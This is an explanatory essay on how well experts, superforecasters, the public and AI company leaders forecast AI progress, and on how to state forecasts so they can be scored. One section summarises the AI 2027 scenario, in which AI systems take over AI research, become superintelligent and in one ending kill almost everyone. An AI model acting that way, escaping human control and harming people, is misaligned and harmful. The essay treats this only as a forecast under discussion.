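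Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own subjects were about equally accurate, so the experts' better results on AI don't show that they had better judgement in general. Climate experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but this made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

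Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule.

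The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on long-term risks to humanity deserved more trust. They found no correlation between accuracy in forecasting short-term outcomes, such as benchmark scores, and how dangerous people thought AI was. More of the questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

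### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Participants in the 2022 tournament had to forecast up to three years ahead. In a later survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, about a year ahead.

Epoch AI reports that AI Digest recruited these forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. If hype distorted anyone's forecasts, it should have made theirs much too high.

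| Benchmark | Task | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking contests for professionals | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

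The forecasts were good overall. The largest miss was on Cybench, partly because many respondents wrongly expected AI laboratories to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 percent too low, and those who answered afterwards about 10 percent too high. The combined median happened to fall almost exactly on the result.

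Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is no better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent every time.

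Their worst numerical forecast was for the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income, stated per year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They expected $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of those who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

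The forecasters also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6 percent did.

Some respondents added ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, but only 58 percent did on revenue. These figures are weaker evidence of good calibration than they seem, because everyone was predicting the same seven results, and if the year had gone differently, most of the ranges could have been right or wrong together.

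Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. As in the tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term forecasts were more likely to be right.

### What experts expected

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends new questions every month to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the forecasts are for dates years away, but AI systems have already exceeded several of them.

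One forecast concerned the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI could already solve. That is a good reason not to call the jump enormous, but the forecast was for the best single model, and it put the 33 percent score five years too late.

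In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's "time horizon", which measures software tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. The survey asked about the longest tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, and that figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

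By then, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did. Among people who had also answered in 2025, superforecasters' estimates of AI's importance to society by 2040 had risen about twice as much as experts' estimates.

Experts disagreed widely about AI's progress in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a LEAP question from 2025 about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this a probability of 81 percent (presumably or more), and another quarter gave it 30 percent (presumably or less). After the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49, where lower is better. A summary of what "experts" expected on such a question leaves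 out most of the information.

Ordinary AI researchers were further off. AI Impacts surveyed them in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of that kind was about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the same survey, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. The survey may therefore have missed the people who knew most about the newest models.

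Nobody can score the researchers' dates for human-level AI yet, but the dates have moved earlier with each survey. In 2016, the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. (Other accounts give 2060 for the 2022 survey, and a differently worded question in 2024 produced 2098.) If each estimate had already reflected all the evidence, the next would have been about as likely to be later as earlier, and the chance of three earlier dates in a row would have been about one in eight. The pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the researchers have persistently underestimated AI progress.

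*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance by 2028 of building a website that processes payments and of fine-tuning a language model. They expected faster progress on programming work they knew well than on original mathematics.

### Todd's comparison

Todd compared forecasts with results in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. LEAP supports part of this ranking. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of its questions, and that the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading laboratories.

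Even Todd's hopeful forecast for FrontierMath soon proved too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027, a forecast that scores 0.86.

He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one in case the change did not last. He also misread low scores. If each new generation of models doubles the score on a test, 2 percent becomes 4, 8, 16 and then 32. A forecaster who sees the small first gain and expects another two points each time will predict scores that are far too low.

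The AI Digest respondents did better on the same benchmark. Months before Todd forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, they forecast 40 percent for the end of 2025. Todd's forecast was higher than most of the LEAP panel's. So on this question, newsletter readers with a few years' experience beat a panel that its organisers had chosen for expertise. This was one benchmark, and the readers did not do better on every one, but the result is a reason not to assume that all forecasters share the same bias.

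The timing of Todd's article favours his conclusion, because by October 2026 a forecast for December could have proved too low but not yet too high. Suppose that, of ten forecasts for December, five will turn out too low and five too high. By October AI may have passed three of the low ones, while all the high ones are still open, so there would be three known underestimates and no known overestimates. Todd acknowledges that his median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high.

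This can't explain everything Todd found. The forecasts for the end of 2025 had already come due, and several of the others were wrong by years. Todd also cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the very fast scenario *AI 2027* described. Most expert forecasts were further off than that because they predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

### What company leaders predicted

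Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, reports much worse accuracy in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and graded one as correct. Three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies.

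In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That did not happen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its own staff, which show AI's share of approved code rising from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic was therefore close to 90 percent 14 months after the prediction. Todd's correction works well for Anthropic, but if Amodei meant all the code in the world, the forecast was much further off.

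A company can reach such a share without automating its programmers' jobs. Anthropic also estimated how much research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That estimate rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, which was still far below the share of code.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produced. The ledger lists this as a miss. But Altman said only that it might happen, and by early 2026 the Microsoft engineers who adopted programming agents were completing about 24 percent more pull requests. He seems to have been early by some months for programming, and by an unknown amount for most other work.

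Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 has been the least accurate. By September 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Musk was wrong if "smarter" covers all intellectual work, and nobody yet knows how far off his date was.

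Todd's correction therefore fits claims about particular skills that the companies were already building, but it doesn't support the boldest claims about general superiority. Some of what leaders say can't be scored. Altman, for example, has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon", which sets no deadline. On a stricter question with a deadline, the LEAP panel's median expert gave an even chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032.

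### Capability and economic change

The writer Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but says this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. He asks where the growth, the job losses and the changes to daily life are.

Business surveys support his observation. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Much of that period came before the best programming agents. Executives also might not notice a gain of half a percent, but they would probably notice an effect large enough to transform an economy.

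The table sets forecasts of AI's economic and social effects beside the results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
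| Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters expected none | None so far |

Forecasters underestimated what AI companies would earn, overestimated how much the public would worry, and correctly predicted that the economy as a whole would carry on much as before, so they were not simply too optimistic about economic effects. Hanania's complaint applies to people who promised a transformation by now, which few of the forecasters in these exercises did.

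AI revenue can grow several times over in a year and still be too small to noticeably raise national economic growth. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion is about a third of 1 percent of it, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. Customers may also gain more from AI than they pay for it, but that gain would have to become very large before it showed up in GDP.

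The harder forecasts cannot be scored yet. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. LEAP's experts thought generative AI would assist 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. The public's median answer was 10 percent, according to Portfolio. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) puts the share at about 4 percent in November 2024.

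Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a study in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public forecast economic growth under three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. They expected moderate progress to raise annual growth by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Even with rapid progress, only people from the AI industry expected growth above 4 percent a year. Klement concludes that the economic impact will be moderate at best, and suspects that the people from the industry were promoting their own business.

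In *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, Chivers (2026) apparently described the same study and told readers to expect substantial gains, with growth in the fastest scenarios at levels unseen since the Second World War. Both summaries are defensible, because Klement stressed the likelier scenarios and Chivers the most dramatic one. Klement may also be right to suspect self-interest, but that suspicion is not enough to justify ignoring the experts. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts, who could have had the same motive, forecast capability more accurately than the superforecasters did.

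### How the choice of questions decides who looks right

AI Forecast Ledger openly selects "the loudest public predictions". Such a list will make forecasters as a group look too optimistic even when they are not.

Scoring only the boldest or most cautious forecasts can make an unbiased group look biased. Suppose some capability will arrive in 2028, and 100 people predict dates spread evenly from 2023 to 2033. Their median is exactly right. The ten boldest predictions, all for 2023, make headlines, and a tally of only those ten will show ten failures. Someone who collects the ten most cautious forecasts will find that each was about five years too late, and may conclude that forecasters always underestimate progress.

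The grading of forecasts is also a problem. The ledger, like the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, grades Hinton's forecast by the number of radiologists, though the forecast was about reading scans. The only success it records is the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had a bet about it with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16 percent or more, and Christiano had put it at 8. At 16 percent, Yudkowsky's Brier score would be 0.71, which is better than Christiano's 0.85 but much worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by treating it as a coin toss. Recording his forecast as a "hit" suggests he knew the medal was coming, when he had only thought it more likely than others did.

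Tournaments built around benchmarks tend to make forecasts of AI progress look too low. Researchers usually write a benchmark for skills that AI systems are just beginning to acquire, companies then train their models to do well on it, and the best score so far can never fall. If the organisers had asked about household robots or privately owned driverless cars, their forecasters might well have looked too hopeful, as researchers in 2016 did about folding laundry. Almost everyone underestimated AI in recent forecasts about mathematics and programming, but this is much less certain for other abilities.

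A platform can have a good overall record and still forecast AI badly. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the researchers found consistent errors in some highly consequential areas. Suppose a platform gives a set of events a 20 percent chance each, 5 percent of them are about AI, and half of those AI events happen. If the other forecasts are perfectly calibrated, 21.5 percent of all the events in the set will happen. The platform's overall calibration will look excellent, even though its AI forecasts are off by 30 percentage points.

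## How to state a forecast so that it can be checked and is not misread

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the most widely read AI forecasts of 2025, is a story in which an American company automates programming in early 2027. Its AI systems then take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster, in an "intelligence explosion". By the end of the year they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every intellectual task. In one of the two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down in time to keep control.

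Many people read AI 2027 as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought AGI was more likely to arrive later.

Gary Marcus called the AI 2027 scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and repeated this in November 2025 in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He granted that events could unfold exactly as described, but thought it vastly more likely that they would not. Any detailed story is unlikely to come true in every detail. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11 percent.

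Eli Lifland, one of the authors, accepts this. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP), he says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He gave perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story. He also explains why a forecaster can't just write down the most likely event for each month. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening in any month, the most likely version of each month leaves it out. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 63 percent, so a story without any would be too uneventful.

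### Mode, median and mean

According to Lifland, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team began writing in 2024. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's own was 2031. The team kept 2027 because moving the whole story by a year would have been a lot of work, and 2027 was still at or near the most likely year for each of them.

The most likely year, or mode, can come well before the median because waiting times are lopsided. An event can't arrive before today, but it can arrive many decades late. A common way to describe such a wait is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the median wait is $m$ years and $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the forecaster is, then

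$$\text{mode} = m\,e^{-\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{mean} = m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

The table uses a median of 5 years and $\sigma = 1$. These are not the authors' figures.

| Summary | Wait | Date, if forecast in April 2025 | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.8 years | February 2027 | 16% |
| Median | 5 years | April 2030 | 50% |
| Mean | 8.2 years | Mid-2033 | 69% |

A forecaster with one set of beliefs could therefore truthfully answer "2027", "2030" or "2033". On these figures, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but it has only a 13 percent chance, so the forecaster expects it to pass without AGI.

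The mean is the least useful of the three, because a few enormous answers can dominate it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives an extreme example from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey asked one group how many years it would take to reach an even chance of every occupation being automated. The median answer was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000.

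### The critique of the model

Alongside the story, the authors published a numerical model of when an AI could do all the programming that a leading company's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Lifland put a 45 percent chance on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before.

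If a forecast assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, the result depends heavily on how much less. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 5 ÷ 0.1, or 50 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. If each doubling takes only 5 percent less time, this happens after 100 months. A small change in a number that nobody can measure well therefore moves the date by more than four years.

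In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal objected that the model had very little data behind it, especially for this assumption, and that the authors had chosen the shape of the curve arbitrarily. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the exact shape was fairly arbitrary but still thought faster-than-exponential growth plausible. They conceded several faults:

- A graph they had shared online did not closely match a typical run of the model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.
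- The case they labelled "exponential" still sped up once AI began to help with research.
- They had adjusted a forecast for one benchmark by judgement, on top of the curve they fitted to the data, without making this clear enough.
- One of their arguments for superexponential growth was bad, and they withdrew it.

Lifland and his coauthors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in their model. At first Lifland did not expect the critique to change their medians much, but he later said it might. By July his median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

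Another reader pointed out that extending a measured trend provides a different sort of evidence from the intuition of capable people, expressed through curves they have chosen. This distinction applies to most forecasts of this kind. Lifland mostly agreed, and said the number of inputs the authors had set by judgement was a reason to trust the model less, but he thought intuition was unavoidable in forecasting AGI. He may be right, but readers can allow for intuition only if the forecaster marks which inputs come from data.

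### The headlines of January 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). Its forecast for the full automation of programming was three to five years later than the previous model's. Newspapers reported this as experts delaying the end of the world.

Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of the *Guardian*'s story, set 2027 beside new dates of the early 2030s for autonomous programming and 2034 for superintelligence. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that some of the team had expected later dates, but still compared that estimate with the new figures as if they measured the same thing.

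AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the press had compared an old mode (the most likely date) with the output of a new model run on median inputs. It added that several articles had mistaken the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, although the default settings were Lifland's. The next table compares equivalent figures.

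| Median date for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | End of 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | Start of 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but a reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have thought they had moved by seven years.

The authors share the blame for this. They admitted that they had not given their old medians or their new mode much prominence, and they added a note about the mode to the scenario's opening page only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Far more people see a title than a footnote, so it was easy to foresee that the title *AI 2027* would leave readers with one date.

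Marcus went further than the newspapers in November 2025. After Kokotajlo had said his estimate was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 and never had been. If Kokotajlo's uncertainty had the shape used in the first table, moving his median from mid-2028 to mid-2030 would have cut his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 from about 43 percent in April to 22 percent in November. That is a large fall, but 22 percent is still too high to rule out AGI by then.

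### How fast events moved against the scenario

Because the AI 2027 scenario contained dated numbers, AI Futures Project could measure how far events had fallen behind it. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) assigned each measure a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 0.65.

Results varied a lot between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 percent. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical fast run of the old model, which put it about on schedule, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph that titotal had criticised, which made the same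 progress look a third too slow.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep these from dominating. This gave between 58 and 66 percent. Across individual predictions, the mean would have been 75 percent and the median 84 percent. The authors explained their choice and published the alternatives, which matters because they were grading themselves.

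Knowing the pace of events makes it simple to revise the scenario's dates. If events move at a fraction $k$ of the scenario's speed, something the scenario places $t$ months after publication should happen after $t/k$ months. The scenario's intelligence explosion runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication.

| Pace | Explosion begins | Explosion ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
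| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

This assumes that the pace stays constant and that events follow the same path, only more slowly. The authors expected computing power to grow more slowly in later years, so they moved the 65 percent dates later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had done the grading, added a note raising their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent. Soon afterwards, the group gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and how they were averaged.

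### Back to 2027

The forecasts had already started shifting to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. After four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November that the company was progressing roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI.

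Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without the AI ones. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. They also estimated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

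A year after Marcus declared the scenario postponed, its authors again expected its central event in the original year. He may still be right about 2027, but he treated a change in someone's median forecast as if it had settled the matter.

The new forecast needs caution too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check how strong it is. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thought people should have expected most of this months earlier.

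In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend implied. His data are about work that people need done, which is an advantage over benchmarks, but they include little or nothing from Anthropic, whose acceleration changed the authors' minds.

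The November update also repeated an old mistake. Its full title said that the intelligence explosion looked like it would happen in 2027 "after all", while the text gave probabilities and conditions. If it doesn't happen in 2027, critics will quote the title.

### How wording changes the answer

Respondents can misread a question as easily as those reporting the result. In the 2023 survey that Grace and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, some AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

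An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the dates forecast for the two are 69 years apart. The researchers could not explain the gap. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations, or imagined employers adopting the machines, although the question told them not to. Those asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder.

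The answers also depended on the form of the question. Half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities ("When will there be a 50 percent chance?"), and the rest gave probabilities for set years ("How likely is this within 20 years?"). For the question about tasks, answers to the first form put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight.

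Adamczewski found that people had reported the forecast date for automating tasks far more widely than the date for automating occupations. He recommends combining the two forecasts and giving two dates, each with a probability, instead of a single date. By his analysis, the median expert thought full automation was 20 percent likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80 percent likely by 2103. He also recommends showing how much the experts disagreed. A quarter gave it less than a 1 percent chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent.

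Combining the answers doesn't explain the contradiction between them. It does stop a writer from choosing whichever date suits the argument.

A mistake of a different kind appeared in a report on the LEAP expert panel. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In fact the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that a rapid scenario best matched events. Someone can give very different answers to these two questions. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 5 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10 percent to choose it anyway. Her best estimate of the panel's vote is then

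$$0.05 \times 90\% + 0.95 \times 10\% = 14\%,$$

nearly three times her real probability.

A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem, and titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 model, wrote it up. The institute corrected the wording in its report. It also reasonably defended the question by pointing out that people can count votes in 2030 but may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". But the correction couldn't reveal what respondents had meant, and at least one admitted he had misread the question. Asking respondents for both the probability and the expected vote would have avoided this.

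### Extrapolating a benchmark

Percentages can mislead forecasters even when everyone agrees on the question. Todd's forecasts were too low partly because small gains on low scores looked like slow progress. Small gains near 100 percent can be just as misleading, since a system that improves from 96 to 98 percent fails half as often.

Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike. For a score $p$, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

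$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When the chance of solving a problem rises from 2 to 4 percent, the odds rise from 2 to 98 to 4 to 96, or by a factor of 2.04. A rise from 10 to about 18 percent multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the two are equal steps in terms of odds.

The next table extends the rise from 2 to 4 percent in three ways.

| Model generation | Add two points | Double the score | Equal steps in log-odds |
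|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 5 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 6 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 7 | 14% | 128% | 60% |
| 8 | 16% | Impossible | 75% |

Doubling works well at first but soon predicts impossible scores. The log-odds line rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off below 100.

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to about 41 percent at the end of 2025. If the score had kept rising at the same rate in log-odds, it would have reached about 90 percent in September 2026, compared with about 70 percent if it had kept rising at the same rate in percentage points. The actual score was 94 percent. This is one example, chosen after the result was known, and progress on SWE-bench in early 2025 was much slower than forecasters expected, whichever scale is used.

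Anyone using the method has to correct for guessing and for faulty questions. On a test with four choices per question, a program that only guesses scores about 25 percent. If faulty questions limit the best possible score to 95 percent, then a score of 40 percent is only (40 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25), or 21 percent of the way from guessing to the best possible score. The choice of ceiling can decide the forecast. *AI 2027* and titotal disagreed about a curve for one benchmark that levelled off at 0.5. *AI 2027* rejected the curve because reference solutions already scored 1.0. Very low scores are also noisy, since on a test of 100 questions the difference between 2 and 4 percent is two questions.

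### From a vague prediction to one that can be scored

Suppose someone predicts in May 2026 that AI will soon do a software engineer's work. Nobody could ever show the prediction to be right or wrong. Turning it into a useful forecast takes six steps.

The forecaster should begin by defining the event, such as an AI system succeeding 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) explains that standard measures of accuracy work only when the event is clear and the forecaster states a numerical probability. Human-level AI is difficult to define clearly. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, reports that a colleague knew of at least five different definitions. Even a precise definition can leave out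 what matters, since a system could pass the 40-hour test and still fail at the untidy work that Naam describes. Asking several overlapping questions reduces this risk, but they take more work to write and are dull to answer.

The forecast also needs a rule for settling the question. Here the question could be settled by the first figure of 40 hours or more that METR publishes for any model, and cancelled if METR stops measuring. The cancellation clause matters because the AI Futures Project expects time horizons to become harder to measure as systems improve. Fixing the rule in advance stops the forecaster from reinterpreting the question later, but the rule can turn out to be a poor one. *AI 2027* used an opinion poll to measure how much attention the public paid to AI. This became its worst miss, and the forecasters came to think they should have chosen a better measure. The honest response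 is to record the miss and write a better question next time.

The forecaster then gives a distribution, such as 20 percent by March 2027, 50 percent by the end of 2027 and 80 percent by the end of 2029. Three points are enough to show that the forecast is lopsided and to keep readers from mistaking the median for the most likely year. The remaining 20 percent covers later dates and the possibility that the event never happens. Headlines rarely have room for three dates, so if only one fits, the forecaster should at least say whether it is the median or the most likely year.

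The fourth step is to compare the forecast with a trend line. METR had just published a time horizon of about 3.1 hours. Reaching 40 hours takes 3.7 doublings, so the trend gets there in about August 2027 if each doubling takes four months, and in July 2028 if each takes seven. A forecaster who says 2035 has to explain what will slow the trend. In the 2022 tournament, typical participants did no better than a simple trend rule, which is fair evidence for making this comparison over a few years. The comparison is less helpful when the trend changes, as it may have done in 2026. Agreement between several trend lines can also mislead if they share a source. In November the AI Futures Project's simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, but most of them relied on information from Anthropic.

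The forecaster should then log every change, with its date and the reason for it. Kokotajlo's log shows a median for AGI of about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 from late 2022, with further changes after that. The earliest figures are reconstructed from probabilities he gave at the time. Such a log lets readers compare one median with another and see whether a forecaster keeps moving in the same direction. I. J. Good left this kind of record in the 1960s only because he published several estimates. No experiment seems to have shown that keeping a log makes forecasts more accurate, so the case for keeping one is that it prevents confusion.

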